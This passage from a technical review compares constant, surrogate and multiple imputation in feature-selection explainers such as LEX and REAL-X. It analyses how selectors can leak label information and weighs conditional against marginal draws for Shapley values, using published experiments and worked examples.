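The same applies to x11 in S1. *Hide&Seek* proves that when a constant replaces hidden features, a selector can leave out x11 in at least half the rows without losing accuracy. It can hide x11 whenever the value is negative, and the predictor then treats the constant as a sign that x11 is negative. A random draw doesn't give this information, because it is positive half the time.

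*Hide&Seek* argues that conditional draws make leakage impossible when each feature is either fully visible or fully hidden. The visible features come from real inputs and the hidden ones from the correct conditional distribution, so the completed inputs should have the same distribution as real ones. If the match is exact, the predictor cannot distinguish real values from imputed ones.

This holds if the selection is chosen in advance or at random, but a selector chooses it after seeing the values. Suppose again that the selector keeps x11 when it is positive and hides it when it is negative. Because the features are independent, a standard normal draw is exactly the right conditional draw. But x11 is now positive in 75% of the completed rows instead of 50%, because it is always positive when kept and positive half the time when redrawn. A negative value also means that the original was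 negative, since the selector keeps only positive ones. The code is much weaker than when a constant replaces the hidden values, but it is still present.

*Hide&Seek* acknowledges this problem for a different imputer. Its appendix also tests knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features, designed so that swapping any fixed set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The appendix notes that this guarantee fails when the set depends on the data. The argument for conditional draws also requires that the set not depend on the data.

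An invented example shows how much information a selector can pass on through the values it keeps. Each input has 100 columns of independent standard normal noise, along with other features that determine whether the class is A or B. The selector computes the class from these other features and then hides them. It keeps the ten largest noise values for class A and the ten smallest for class B, and the imputer redraws the other 90 from the correct distribution.

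On average, the ten largest of 100 standard normal values add up to 17.3, and the ten smallest to −17.3. The 90 new values add up to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5. The ten kept values also vary somewhat, so the total has a standard deviation of about 9.7. A jointly trained predictor that predicts "A" whenever the total is positive would therefore be right about 96% of the time, even though none of the visible columns is related to the class.

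| Noise columns kept | Accuracy from the sum, one draw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 96% |

With a constant, one column would be enough for perfect accuracy, so encoding takes considerably more features with random draws. A selector penalized for each feature would use this code only if the real evidence required many features or predicted the class less well. Training might also never produce this code. But averaging over more draws makes the code easier to read, because the ten kept values stay the same while the noise in the other 90 averages out. With many draws, the predictor would almost always be right.

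Holding the predictor fixed removes this particular code. A predictor trained accurately on complete inputs ignores the noise columns, as does a surrogate trained on random masks, so keeping extreme values in them doesn't help the selector. The selector can still influence the predictions of either model by choosing which real evidence to show, as REAL-X's selector did, because neither approach enforces the no-leakage condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues.

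This narrows the case for multiple imputation. Random draws have a clear advantage over a jointly trained predictor that receives a constant in place of removed features, because they hide which features were removed. Any advantage over a surrogate has to come from estimating the conditional average more accurately or from leaving an existing model unchanged.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in text in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. A selector may tend to keep a full stop in positive reviews and leave it out of negative ones. The full stop then predicts the label in the selected text, although it doesn't in the original reviews. In one example, which they admit is cherry-picked, the selector chose only a full stop from a beer review, and the predictor correctly answered "positive".

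Their main experiment is weaker evidence. They trained a predictor on the 10% of words chosen by a selector that was not trained to help it, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% from the same words, so those words contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised the training examples more than it had learned a code.

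If a meaningless pattern signals "positive" only because of how the selector uses it, another selector can find the same pattern in negative reviews. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues train an attacker to pick words that make the predictor give the wrong answer, and train the predictor to answer 50–50 on those words. Their method replaces hidden words with zeros, but this training doesn't depend on the zeros, so researchers could fill in the hidden words with random draws instead.

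In their multiple-imputation experiments, Senetaire and colleagues trained the selector and predictor together on S1 to S3 and Switching Panels, and fixed the predictor before training the selector only on CelebA Smile. In most of these experiments, the selector could therefore have used telling values to pass a code to the predictor. The false discovery rate on Switching Panels would not detect such a code if it used only values from the correct panel.

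## Experiments comparing constant and multiple imputation

A perfect surrogate and a perfect imputer would give the same prediction for every selection of features, because both estimate the average prediction over the hidden values. Only experiments can show which gets closer to that average in practice. In 2023, Senetaire and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using the LEX framework to change how a model replaces hidden features while keeping most of its other parts the same.

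### Three versions of one model

The researchers compared three versions of LEX:

- Joint constant: zero replaces every hidden feature, and the selector and predictor train together, as in L2X and INVASE.
- Surrogate constant: zero replaces every hidden feature, but the predictor trains on random masks, as in REAL-X.
- Multiple imputation: random draws replace the hidden features, and the selector and predictor train together.

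All three versions select a fixed number of features, whereas INVASE and REAL-X penalise each selected feature. The comparison therefore tests only how those methods hide features.

For each of S1, S2 and S3, the researchers generated five datasets with 10,000 training rows and 10,000 test rows. They trained a separate model for each version, dataset and number of features from 2 to 9, 360 in total. For Switching Panels, they made new pairs of digits and garments in each of five runs.

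They scored each model on 100 random selections per test example, so a selector's uncertainty counts as error. For example, a selector that keeps each relevant feature with probability 0.9 has a true positive rate of 90%, even if rounding its probabilities would give a perfect selection. They published the results as curves without a table of values, and they reported which version did better but rarely by how much.

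### Results on S1 to S3

On S3, where five of the 11 features matter in every row, multiple imputation selected features better than both constant versions once the number of selected features came close to five. It also predicted more accurately. On S1, where three or five features matter, it did better than them as the number approached five. On S2, it was usually better above five, but its results varied more between datasets. Senetaire and colleagues do not claim a general advantage for smaller selections.

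The joint constant version probably falls behind at this point because its predictor can use the mask to determine which formula applies. A selector for S3 can therefore keep a column of noise instead of x11 without losing accuracy, even though its true positive rate is then 80% instead of 100%. The random draws in multiple imputation hide the mask, so the same selection would lower accuracy. Senetaire and colleagues report that, with multiple imputation, the selector chose x11 as soon as it could keep enough features to include every relevant one.

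This explanation does not account for the surrogate's lower scores. A perfect surrogate would also lose accuracy without x11, so those scores must come from imperfect learning, either in the surrogate or in the selector that relies on it.

The experiment gave multiple imputation an advantage, because the researchers drew hidden values from the exact distribution that had generated the data, a standard normal, while the surrogate had to learn its predictions from 10,000 rows. This advantage is small if one already knows that the features are independent and normal, because 10,000 rows are enough to estimate a feature's mean to within about 0.01. It could be much larger for correlated features, whose joint distribution is harder to learn.

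Zero was also a strong choice of constant on these tables. The features are independent and average zero, so zero is the conditional mean of every hidden feature, whatever the visible ones are. The joint versions therefore compare random draws with a sensible single guess.

Some of the difference in accuracy may come from overfitting. When Oosterhuis and colleagues trained a network on all 11 features, using S1's formulas and the same number of rows, its AUROC on new data was 0.558, compared with 0.818 for a network given just the relevant features. Networks evidently memorise noise easily at this sample size. Redrawing hidden values at every training step makes memorising harder, which could help multiple imputation even where encoding is not a problem. Random masks should help the surrogate similarly.

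All three versions selected features better than SENN, a self-explaining neural network that calculates a coefficient for each feature from the whole input, multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. The researchers ranked features by the size of their coefficients, which can miss x11 because its sign can change the other features' coefficients while its own stays near zero.

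### Results on Switching Panels

On SP-MNIST, where the label is the digit, Senetaire and colleagues drew hidden pixels from a mixture of logistics, which picks a cluster of similar pictures and then draws each pixel separately. At a selection rate of about 10%, this version selected fewer pixels from the garment's panel than either constant version, and it was about as accurate as a classifier that received whole images (97%). On SP-FashionMNIST, near the expected selection rate of 25%, two kinds of multiple imputation did better than constants with and without a surrogate.

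In the main comparison on SP-MNIST, the surrogate used zero as its constant. Senetaire and colleagues report in their appendix that zero performs poorly on this dataset and that 3 was the best constant they tried, but they report no direct comparison between 3 and multiple imputation. The main result therefore shows that multiple imputation beats zero, REAL-X's usual constant, but does not show whether it beats a well-chosen constant.

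The researchers also ran L2X, INVASE and REAL-X, each with its original way of limiting the selection. Multiple imputation still did best near the expected selection rate. The accuracy of the three older methods did not fall as they selected fewer pixels, which Senetaire and colleagues take as a sign of encoding. This is reasonable, since a predictor that relies on the visible part of a digit should eventually become less accurate as it receives less of the digit.

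### Whether the comparison with LIME and SHAP is fair

Near the 10% rate, multiple imputation also selected fewer pixels from the wrong panel than LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP, which trains a network to output SHAP scores in one pass. These three methods explained separate classifiers trained on whole images, and the pixels with the largest absolute scores counted as their selections.

LIME was at a disadvantage because it scores segments of an image rather than single pixels. The images had about 25 segments on average, each with roughly 63 pixels. A selection of 157 pixels therefore covers about two and a half segments, and the researchers chose the pixels for the half segment at random. A LEX selector can follow the stroke of a digit much more closely.

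The test may also have penalized SHAP for describing its classifier correctly. SHAP compares each image with other panel images, half of which have the digit on the opposite side. Replacing garment pixels with pixels from those images can add part of a second digit and change the prediction. The garment pixels do affect the classifier's output in that comparison, but the test counts all of them as errors.

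LEX and SHAP also have different purposes. LEX trains a new selector for each selection rate to find a set of pixels that works well together. SHAP divides the credit for an existing prediction among the pixels, and the highest-scoring pixels need not form the most useful set. The result is good evidence that LEX finds compact selections on these images, but weaker evidence that it explains a given classifier better than SHAP does.

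### Results on CelebA Smile

On CelebA Smile, Senetaire and colleagues tested two kinds of multiple imputation. One used VAEAC, the neural network that completes partly hidden photographs, and the other replaced the hidden pixels with pixels from random photographs. Both performed about as well as constant imputation in selection and accuracy.

Training differed here because the researchers first trained the predictor for 10 epochs (passes through the training data), then fixed it and trained the selector for another 10. The predictor could not learn a code from the selector, so random draws had no code to disrupt. We would expect the tie if multiple imputation helps mainly by preventing encoding during joint training. But joint training can't explain all the results, because the surrogate on S1 to S3 and Switching Panels did not train on the selector's masks either, and it still did worse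 than multiple imputation.

The test may also have been too coarse to distinguish between the methods. The selector chose among 1,024 squares of 4 by 4 pixels, and the researchers tested selection rates of 5% to 20%. At 20%, the selection fits inside the box around the mouth only if the mouth is at least 41 pixels long.

Senetaire and colleagues write that they masked every pixel independently when training the surrogate. If they meant single pixels, each 16-pixel square had a 1 in 65,536 chance of being completely hidden, and only about one training image in 64 would have contained even one such square. The selector's masks hide most squares completely, so the surrogate would have been trained on almost no inputs like those it later received. However, they do not report that it did worse than the other versions.

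They add that selections made with constant imputation look less convincing. This is weak evidence, because a selection can look sensible without accurately describing the model.

### How much the constant matters

Senetaire and colleagues also varied the constant. On S3, they fixed the selection at five features and tried values from −10 to 9, with and without a surrogate. On the other datasets, they varied the constant only for the surrogate.

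| Dataset | Values of the real features | Effect of the constant |
|---|---|---|
| S1 to S3 | Standard normal | 0 is best; on S3, performance falls sharply outside −1 to 1 |
| SP-MNIST | 0 to 1 | Large; 3 is best and 0 does poorly |
| SP-FashionMNIST | 0 to 1 | Smaller than on SP-MNIST, but larger than the effect of changing the type of multiple imputation |
| CelebA Smile | Rescaled colours | Almost none |

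Jethani and colleagues advise choosing a mask value that no feature can take. Senetaire and colleagues call this advice "clearly sub-optimal" based on the result for S3. But their result for SP-MNIST supports the advice, because the best constant, 3, is well outside the range of the pixel values.

The S3 result also does not show whether constants outside the data's range affect performance differently from constants inside it. A standard normal feature lies outside −1 to 1 about 32% of the time, and 98% of rows with 11 such features contain at least one value outside this interval. A constant of 1.5 is therefore an ordinary value. The fall in performance seems to depend on the constant's distance from the mean.

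This fits the suspicion that large constants swamp the real values. With five features visible and a constant of 9, the six hidden features contribute 486 to the input's sum of squares, while the visible ones contribute about 5. The researchers describe the same training settings for every constant and did not give the predictor the mask as a separate input. The experiment therefore can't show whether filling hidden features with any constant makes surrogates worse, or whether only large constants do.

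The choice of constant may matter little for photographs of faces because a uniform 4 by 4 square rarely occurs in a real face. A network can probably recognise such a square as hidden whatever its colour. But in SP-MNIST most of the digit's panel is black, which has the value zero, so a square filled with zeros can look like ordinary background.

These results don't give a general rule for choosing a constant. On S3, accuracy fell along with the quality of the selection, so a developer could have found a good constant by checking accuracy alone. Relying on accuracy is riskier on SP-MNIST, because the selector can raise it by using the constant to draw in the image.

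### Selectors that draw the digit

Pictures of the surrogate's selections provide the most serious evidence against it. On SP-MNIST, Senetaire and colleagues averaged 100 selections for several constants, at a selection rate of 5% (about 78 pixels). With a constant of −1, the selector reproduced the shape of the correct digit in both panels, including the one with the garment. With 1 and 3, it seemed to select the negative of the digit's shape in the correct panel. With 0, it seemed to reconstruct the whole image.

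Brightness probably explains the difference. If hidden pixels are set to −1, every visible pixel is brighter than its hidden neighbours, even a black one (0). The selector can then draw a bright 4 on a dark background anywhere in the image by selecting pixels in that shape. If hidden pixels are set to 3, they are brighter than any real pixel, so the selector can outline the digit by revealing dark pixels around it.

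Training on random masks should prevent this in theory, because a perfect surrogate's predictions don't depend on the shape of the mask. But choosing pixels by coin flip leaves about half of them visible, so the surrogate is never trained on a mask that keeps only 5% of the pixels, let alone one shaped like a digit. It has to generalise to these masks, and a mask shaped like a 4 apparently makes it more likely to predict a 4. Senetaire and colleagues describe such selections as a form of cheating.

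The false discovery rate detects only some of this, because it penalises a digit drawn on the garment but not a negative outline in the correct panel. The constant of 3 could have the best score partly because it leads the selector to draw in the right place. EVAL-X might also fail to detect the problem, because it trains on the same kind of masks and could make the same mistake.

With multiple imputation, the selections for the same kind of images depended less on the imputer. Two of the four imputers in these pictures fill in the average values of a cluster, so they add no variation within it. Realistic values may therefore matter more than random ones here. A test with a single realistic value for each hidden pixel would help separate the two effects, but Senetaire and colleagues did not include one.

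### The combination that is missing

On S1 to S3 and Switching Panels, the three versions differ in both the values that replace hidden features and the masks that the predictor trains on.

| Replacement for hidden features | Predictor trained on the selector's masks | Predictor trained on random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Tested | Tested |
| Random draws | Tested | Not tested |

The two versions in the middle column differ only in the replacement values, so the comparison between them is fairly clean evidence that random draws work better than zeros when the selector and predictor train together. The comparison between multiple imputation and the surrogate is harder to interpret, because the surrogate's predictor has to handle every possible mask, while the predictor in multiple imputation trains on the masks it will receive at the end.

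A surrogate trained on random masks that keep about 10% of the pixels would give a fairer comparison on SP-MNIST, because it would have been trained on selections of the right size. Multiple imputation with a separately trained predictor would test the combination missing from the experiments. Separate training would also keep the predictor from learning a code that the selector creates by choosing unusual visible values, which random draws alone do not prevent.

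Each version's accuracy is also measured with its own predictor, so if multiple imputation's predictor had learned such a code, the code would raise its measured accuracy. Scoring all the selections with one independent predictor would reveal at least some of these cases.

Senetaire and colleagues built the image datasets, chose the expected selection rates and proposed the method that did best on Switching Panels. This does not make the results wrong, and they also report the tie on CelebA Smile. But they tried several imputers on SP-MNIST and used one of them in the main comparison, where the surrogate was tested only with zero imputation. Tuning both methods equally would make the comparison more convincing.

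### Why REAL-X did better in its own paper

In the original experiments by Jethani and colleagues, REAL-X had little room for improvement. On S3, it found 93.5% of the relevant features with a false discovery rate of 2.6%. If the surrogate version of LEX had the same false discovery rate, multiple imputation could have lowered that rate by at most 2.6 percentage points.

Part of the difference on S1 and S2 comes from keeping a fixed number of features, which limits the possible scores. On S1, REAL-X had a true positive rate of 98.4% and a false discovery rate of 10.7%. A method that always keeps four features can at best reach 90% and 12.5%, respectively, and one that always keeps five can at best reach 100% and 20%.

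This cannot explain a difference on S3, where every row has five relevant features. Several other settings also changed:

- Jethani and colleagues tried seven penalties for each dataset and kept the one with the highest accuracy, while the LEX experiments set the number of features directly.
- REAL-X decides on each feature separately, but the LEX selector has to draw a set of exactly k features.
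- The original selector had three hidden layers and the predictor two. In the LEX experiments, the selector had two and the predictor three.

The method for training through discrete selections is a less likely cause. Both teams used REBAR, and Senetaire and colleagues got similar predictions and selections on SP-MNIST when they replaced it with REINFORCE or Gumbel-softmax.

A 2024 experiment by Oosterhuis and colleagues suggests how much such settings can matter. They ran the same methods on the formulas of S1, with the same numbers of training and test rows. The table compares their results with those Jethani and colleagues published in 2021.

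| Method | TPR, 2021 | TPR, 2024 | FDR, 2021 | FDR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 98.4% | 99.9% | 10.7% | 41.9% |
| INVASE | 80.6% | 91.0% | 1.3% | 10.2% |
| L2X | 78.5% | 79.2% | 22.0% | 34.7% |

REAL-X found nearly all the relevant features both times, but the later version must have kept about seven features per row on average, up from between four and five in 2021. A change in how strongly the penalty limits the selection would produce this pattern. The false discovery rates of all three methods were 9 to 31 points higher in the later team's experiments. The standard deviations in the LEX experiments do not include this variation, because they come from repeating one set-up on five datasets.

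### No replication so far

No other team appears to have repeated the LEX comparison, and no later paper appears to use Switching Panels or CelebA Smile. Researchers still use the older tables behind S1 to S3, but for other purposes. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* tests a new selector on 100-column versions and copies the competing methods' scores from the INVASE paper. Oosterhuis and colleagues reran the competing methods themselves, but did not vary the imputation.

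The tabular experiments would take little computation to repeat, since they need only small networks and artificial data. Repeating the image experiments would require some guesswork. For example, Senetaire and colleagues report 45,000 training images for Switching Panels in the main text but 48,000 in the appendix.

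## Objections to conditional imputation

The argument for multiple imputation relies on conditional draws. Critics object that using these draws assigns importance to features the model never uses, and that nobody knows the distribution to draw from. Both objections come mainly from research on Shapley values, where it is easy to calculate how the choice of draws affects a score.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

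Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when only the features in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of feature j is the average change in v from revealing j, over all orders of revealing the D features:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|!·(D − |S| − 1)! / D! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

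Suppose a model returns its first input, f(x) = x1, and does not use x2. Both features are standard normal, with correlation r.

| Visible features | v with conditional draws | v with marginal draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | r·x2 | 0 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

With conditional draws, revealing x2 first changes the average prediction from 0 to r·x2, because x2 carries information about x1, while revealing x2 after x1 changes nothing. The average of the two changes is r·x2/2, so x2 gets that score even though the model doesn't use it, and x1 gets the remaining x1 − r·x2/2. With marginal draws, x2 gets zero and x1 gets the whole output.

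If glucose and BMI have a correlation of 0.6, conditional draws split a glucose-only model's output for the patient with a glucose value of 1.5 and a BMI of 1.0 into 1.2 for glucose and 0.3 for BMI. The result is stranger for a patient with average glucose (0) and a BMI of 2, because the prediction is average but glucose scores −0.6 and BMI scores 0.6.

This seems to break the rule, built into Shapley values, that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain that the rule still holds, but for v instead of f. Under conditional draws, v depends on x2 even though f does not. *Null importance* (2026) makes the more general point that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the choice of v.

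### Setting an input or observing a feature

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal draws by treating the model's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish a patient's real BMI from the number in the program's BMI field. Changing the number in that field doesn't change the number in the glucose field. To measure the effect of setting some inputs, we should therefore leave the other inputs at their usual distribution, as marginal draws do.

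Observing a high BMI, by contrast, makes a high glucose value more likely. A conditional draw includes this change, so BMI's score also reflects the effect of glucose. Unlike cc-Shapley, marginal draws require no theory of how glucose and BMI affect each other in the body. The argument for them relies only on the fact that a program's inputs determine its output.

SHAP's inventors defined v with conditional averages and used marginal draws as an approximation that was easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider those improvements a mistake because they think the marginal draws already gave the right quantity.

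Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and took α_j·(x_j − average of x_j) as the correct score, where α_j is the feature's weight. For a linear model, marginal draws give exactly this Shapley value, so marginal scores could differ from the correct score only through sampling error. The experiments show how far conditional scores depart from this formula, but not that the formula is the right standard.

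### Impossible inputs

Frye and colleagues reply that marginal draws evaluate the model on inputs that cannot occur. Their abalone data contain four weights and three lengths, all closely related. A marginal draw can combine the weight of a large animal with the length of a tiny one. The training data contain no such animals, so a neural network's output for them may be arbitrary. AXE excludes unrealistic inputs for the same reason.

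The researchers tested the consequences on artificial data with a known answer. Each of 10,000 rows had 20 features and a hidden value, 0 or 1. In 99% of rows, all 20 features were noisy copies of the hidden value. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features (x1 to x5) were copies of the opposite value. A model called an isolation forest identified every outlier. The researchers counted an explanation as correct only if x1 to x5 had the five highest scores.

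With marginal draws, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional draws had a far lower error rate at every noise level. Marginal draws do worse because they fill the hidden features from a random row, and half of those rows have the opposite hidden value. The completed row then mixes zeros and ones, and the forest often classifies it as an outlier even when the visible features are consistent, so the explanation compares a real outlier with artificial ones.

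This is good evidence that unrealistic inputs can spoil an explanation. But Frye and colleagues drew their conditional samples from the exact distribution that generated the data, so the test does not include the errors an imputer would make.

Unrealistic inputs also make it possible to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, with a penalty whenever changing a person's recorded sex changed the output. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. The overall score for sex fell to zero with marginal draws, but the explanations of the two networks were similar with conditional draws.

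The zero correctly describes how the new network treats the sex column. It would mislead only an auditor who took it to mean that predictions no longer differ between men and women, which they still can because other columns can act as proxies for sex. But the conditional score can be high even for a model that ignores sex and uses only work experience, if experience differs between men and women. An auditor who wants to know whether predictions differ between the sexes can compare the predictions directly, without a Shapley value.

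Frye and colleagues also prove that conditional draws give the same explanation for any two models that agree on all real data. In the example with two copies of a feature, the models that return x1, x2 or their average would all get the same scores, with half the credit going to each column. With marginal draws, the three models would correctly get different scores.

### The loan applicant and the cancer researcher

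Chen and colleagues, who contrasted the loan applicant with the cancer researcher, tested both cases. For the applicant, they trained a logistic regression on loans from a peer-to-peer lender. Each applicant could reset up to ten features to the dataset's average, starting with those an explanation ranked highest. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from marginal draws than when it came from conditional draws.

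The result was bound to favour marginal draws, because resetting a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal score. The experiment does illustrate why the applicant should not rely on conditional draws, which can lead them to change a feature that the bank's formula ignores. Chen and colleagues showed this kind of error in health data on 25,535 people. Their model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included BMI in the explanation, conditional draws assigned it some importance, although it was not an input to the model.

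For the cancer researcher, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and give the rest a weight of zero. Conditional draws recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking. The lasso may give all its weight to a gene that is only correlated with the one that matters, and conditional draws restore some importance to the gene that matters.

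An elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal draws as the lasso did with conditional ones. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the conditional scores took six hours. A researcher who is interested in the data rather than a particular model can therefore avoid conditional imputation, at least when a linear model is adequate.

### How the draws relate to the two ground truths

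Chen and colleagues describe marginal scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data. Their description of marginal scores fits the model ground truth fairly well. Marginal draws always give a score of zero to a feature the model ignores, but they may distort the score of a feature it uses if the model behaves erratically on unrealistic inputs. The distortion should be small for a simple formula or for a network trained on altered inputs, as in FunnyBirds.

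The second description is less precise, because conditional scores do not recover the data ground truth. In the simulator where glucose alone determines who has diabetes, BMI belongs to neither ground truth if the model also uses only glucose, but conditional draws still give it a score. They also give scores to suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being associated with the label.

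Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, holds that conditional scores measure the information each feature carries about the model's output, and that the two kinds of draw suit different questions. Frye and colleagues give evidence that this information is real. They trained random forests to predict whether people had taken LSD from their answers to ten yes-or-no questions about drug use, with a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of questions. The average gain in accuracy from adding a question agreed with that question's conditional score in a single forest trained on all ten.

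Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend marginal draws for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional draws for managing risk. It seems right to treat the choice between them as part of the question being asked, but then a map of conditional scores needs a warning that a high score does not imply that the model uses the feature.

### When the explanation is a selection

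The objection is weaker against selections than against Shapley values. In the model f(x) = x1, the Shapley credit for x2 comes from the case where x2 is visible and x1 is hidden. A selector that can keep only one feature should choose x1 with either kind of draw, because x1 determines the output completely. If x2 has a correlation of 0.6 with x1, showing it instead leaves 64% of the output's variance unexplained.

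With conditional imputation, a feature the model doesn't use can still be selected ahead of those it does, if it summarises several of them. For example, the earlier model outputs 1 when x1 + x2 is positive and ignores x3, a noisy copy of the sum. With conditional draws, a selector limited to one feature would choose x3. With marginal draws, showing x3 leaves the average prediction at 0.5 whatever the value of x3, so the selector would choose x1 or x2.

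This objection matters more when LEX explains an existing model, such as a bank's credit model, than when the selector, imputer and predictor together make the prediction. In that combined system, x3 does affect the output, because the imputer uses its value to draw x1 and x2.

### Errors in the imputer

Conditional imputation requires estimating the conditional average, and an error in that estimate changes the scores. For the glucose-only model, the score of BMI is r·x2/2, so an imputer that estimates the correlation r as 0.4 instead of 0.6 would lower the patient's BMI score from 0.3 to 0.2. Marginal draws avoid this problem because they need only copies of real rows. LEX's imputers for images are all approximations, and their errors are harder to trace than an error in one correlation.

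*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of estimating the average. Some methods use multiple imputation, while others use regression to predict the model's output from the visible features, with either a separate model for each subset or one surrogate for all subsets.

The main simulations used 1,000 training rows and eight normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbouring features. Because the researchers knew the distribution, they could calculate the correct Shapley values for 250 further rows and measure each method's average error.

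Draws from a fitted normal distribution were usually the most accurate, because the data were in fact normal. They did worse when the data came from a skewed distribution with heavy tails. Among methods that didn't assume normality, generative models were usually best at low to moderate correlations, and separate regressions improved as the correlation rose. Marginal draws did well when the features were independent but were often the worst method at high correlations. Their relative accuracy also improved with only 100 training rows, which were too few for the other methods to learn much about how the features depend on one another.

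The correct Shapley values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and colleagues used the same kind of mean squared error as Frye and colleagues. The lowest possible value of this error is also unknown, so it can rank methods but not measure how far they are from perfect. The last column of the table gives the computing time for 250 explanations in one of the simulations.

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 | Wine, 11 | Census income, 14 | Time in simulation |
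|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 | 36 min |
| Normal distribution, draws | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – | 37 min |
| VAEAC, draws | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 | 39 min |
| Projection pursuit, one per subset | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 | 2 min |
| Random forest, one per subset | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 | 59 min |
| Surrogate network, Frye's design | 1.244 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 | 14 h |
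| Surrogate network, Olsen's design | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 | 7.5 h |

Projection pursuit regression adds up smooth curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the features. It did well on the abalone data, where the model being explained was of that type too. Random forests did best on the wine data, where the model being explained was also a random forest. Olsen and colleagues therefore recommend a regression that resembles the model being explained.

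Frye's surrogate had a higher error than marginal draws on the wine and census data, so a poor estimate of the conditional average can be further from the truth than an estimate that ignores the dependence between features. This supports the objection, though the method that did worse was a surrogate, not an imputer. VAEAC, the imputer LEX used for photographs of faces, had a lower error than marginal draws on all four datasets.

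The table also shows multiple imputation doing better against surrogates than it did in 2020, when Frye's surrogate beat conditional draws from a generative model on every dataset. Here VAEAC beat that surrogate design on every dataset and lost to Olsen's design only on the abalone data, by a small margin. The regression methods also had an advantage, because the researchers tuned them but not the sampling methods.

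Olsen's network receives the mask as a second set of inputs, while Frye's marks hidden features with a constant outside the data's range. Olsen's design performs better, which is consistent with the suspicion that the same number should not both replace a feature's value and mark it as hidden. But the two designs also differ in their architecture and in how they choose masks for training, so the results do not prove this.

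Running times depend on how many explanations a user needs. In the simulation, sampling methods could call the model almost 16 million times to explain 250 rows, so they took a long time when the model was slow. Projection pursuit took 99 seconds to train and then explained all 250 rows in half a second. Drawing from the normal distribution took about nine seconds per row.

### A pretrained model for every subset

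Separate regressions are accurate but require a model for every subset of features, or 16,382 models for the 14 census features. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid training these models by using TabPFN, a network that other researchers had already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes a table of labelled examples and a set of new rows, and predicts the labels of the new rows in one pass. To handle a subset of features, they give it only those columns.

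In simulations with normal data, TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, and it beat the generative models when the correlation was 0.5 or 0.9. Sampling from the correct type of distribution was still more accurate. On real data, the version of TabPFN further trained on real tables had an error of 1.136 for abalone and 0.125 for diabetes, both lower than any earlier method's.

TabPFN's gain in speed was larger than its gain in accuracy. On a version of the abalone data with eight features, TabPFN had an error of 1.142 and took four minutes, while VAEAC had an error of 1.180 and took almost 12 hours. On the census data, TabPFN took three days and boosted trees took 35, though boosted trees had a slightly lower error (0.026 against 0.029). TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods ran on ordinary processors, so part of the difference in speed comes from the hardware.

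Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse than tree-based methods when the model being explained has jumps in its output. This description fits the census data but not the wine data. On the wine data, TabPFN's error was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forests, and the version trained only on artificial tables had an error of 0.145, the same as marginal draws.

TabPFN did much worse as a surrogate, so it did not make surrogates obsolete. When the researchers gave it complete rows as examples and marked whole columns as missing in the new rows, its error on the abalone data rose from 1.136 to 5.074. Adding examples with the same gaps brought the error back below 1.2, but separate predictions for each subset still usually did better. Neither approach to separate regression can cover all the subsets of a 784-pixel image, so the results for tables do not show which method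 to use for images.

### How certain a score is

Gnasso gives an upper limit on how much a wrong model of the dependence between features can distort a feature's overall importance, a Shapley value that divides up the variance of the predictive model's output. The error is at most a constant times the square root of 2·KL. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the assumed dependence is from the real one, so the limit is zero if the assumed dependence is right.

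The limit is too loose to be very useful for realistic errors. If a model outputs probabilities, no feature's importance can exceed 0.25, the largest possible variance. But the limit is already above 0.25 if the imputer treats two normal features as independent when their correlation is 0.13.

Gnasso also provides confidence intervals for these scores. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value, which should be about 95% for a 95% interval. In 100 simulated studies with 500 rows and five features, coverage ranged from 91% to 96%. The features were independent, so conditional and marginal draws coincided and there was no dependence to model incorrectly. Gnasso notes that when the assumed dependence is wrong, the interval centres on the wrong value. Collecting more rows would then only narrow the interval around that value.

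### Data with real gaps

In the work described so far, researchers knew the hidden values and withheld them. Many real tables have missing entries that nobody can look up, and Rubin invented multiple imputation for this problem. Golchian and Wright (2025) tested how filling these gaps affects the confidence intervals of importance scores in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*.

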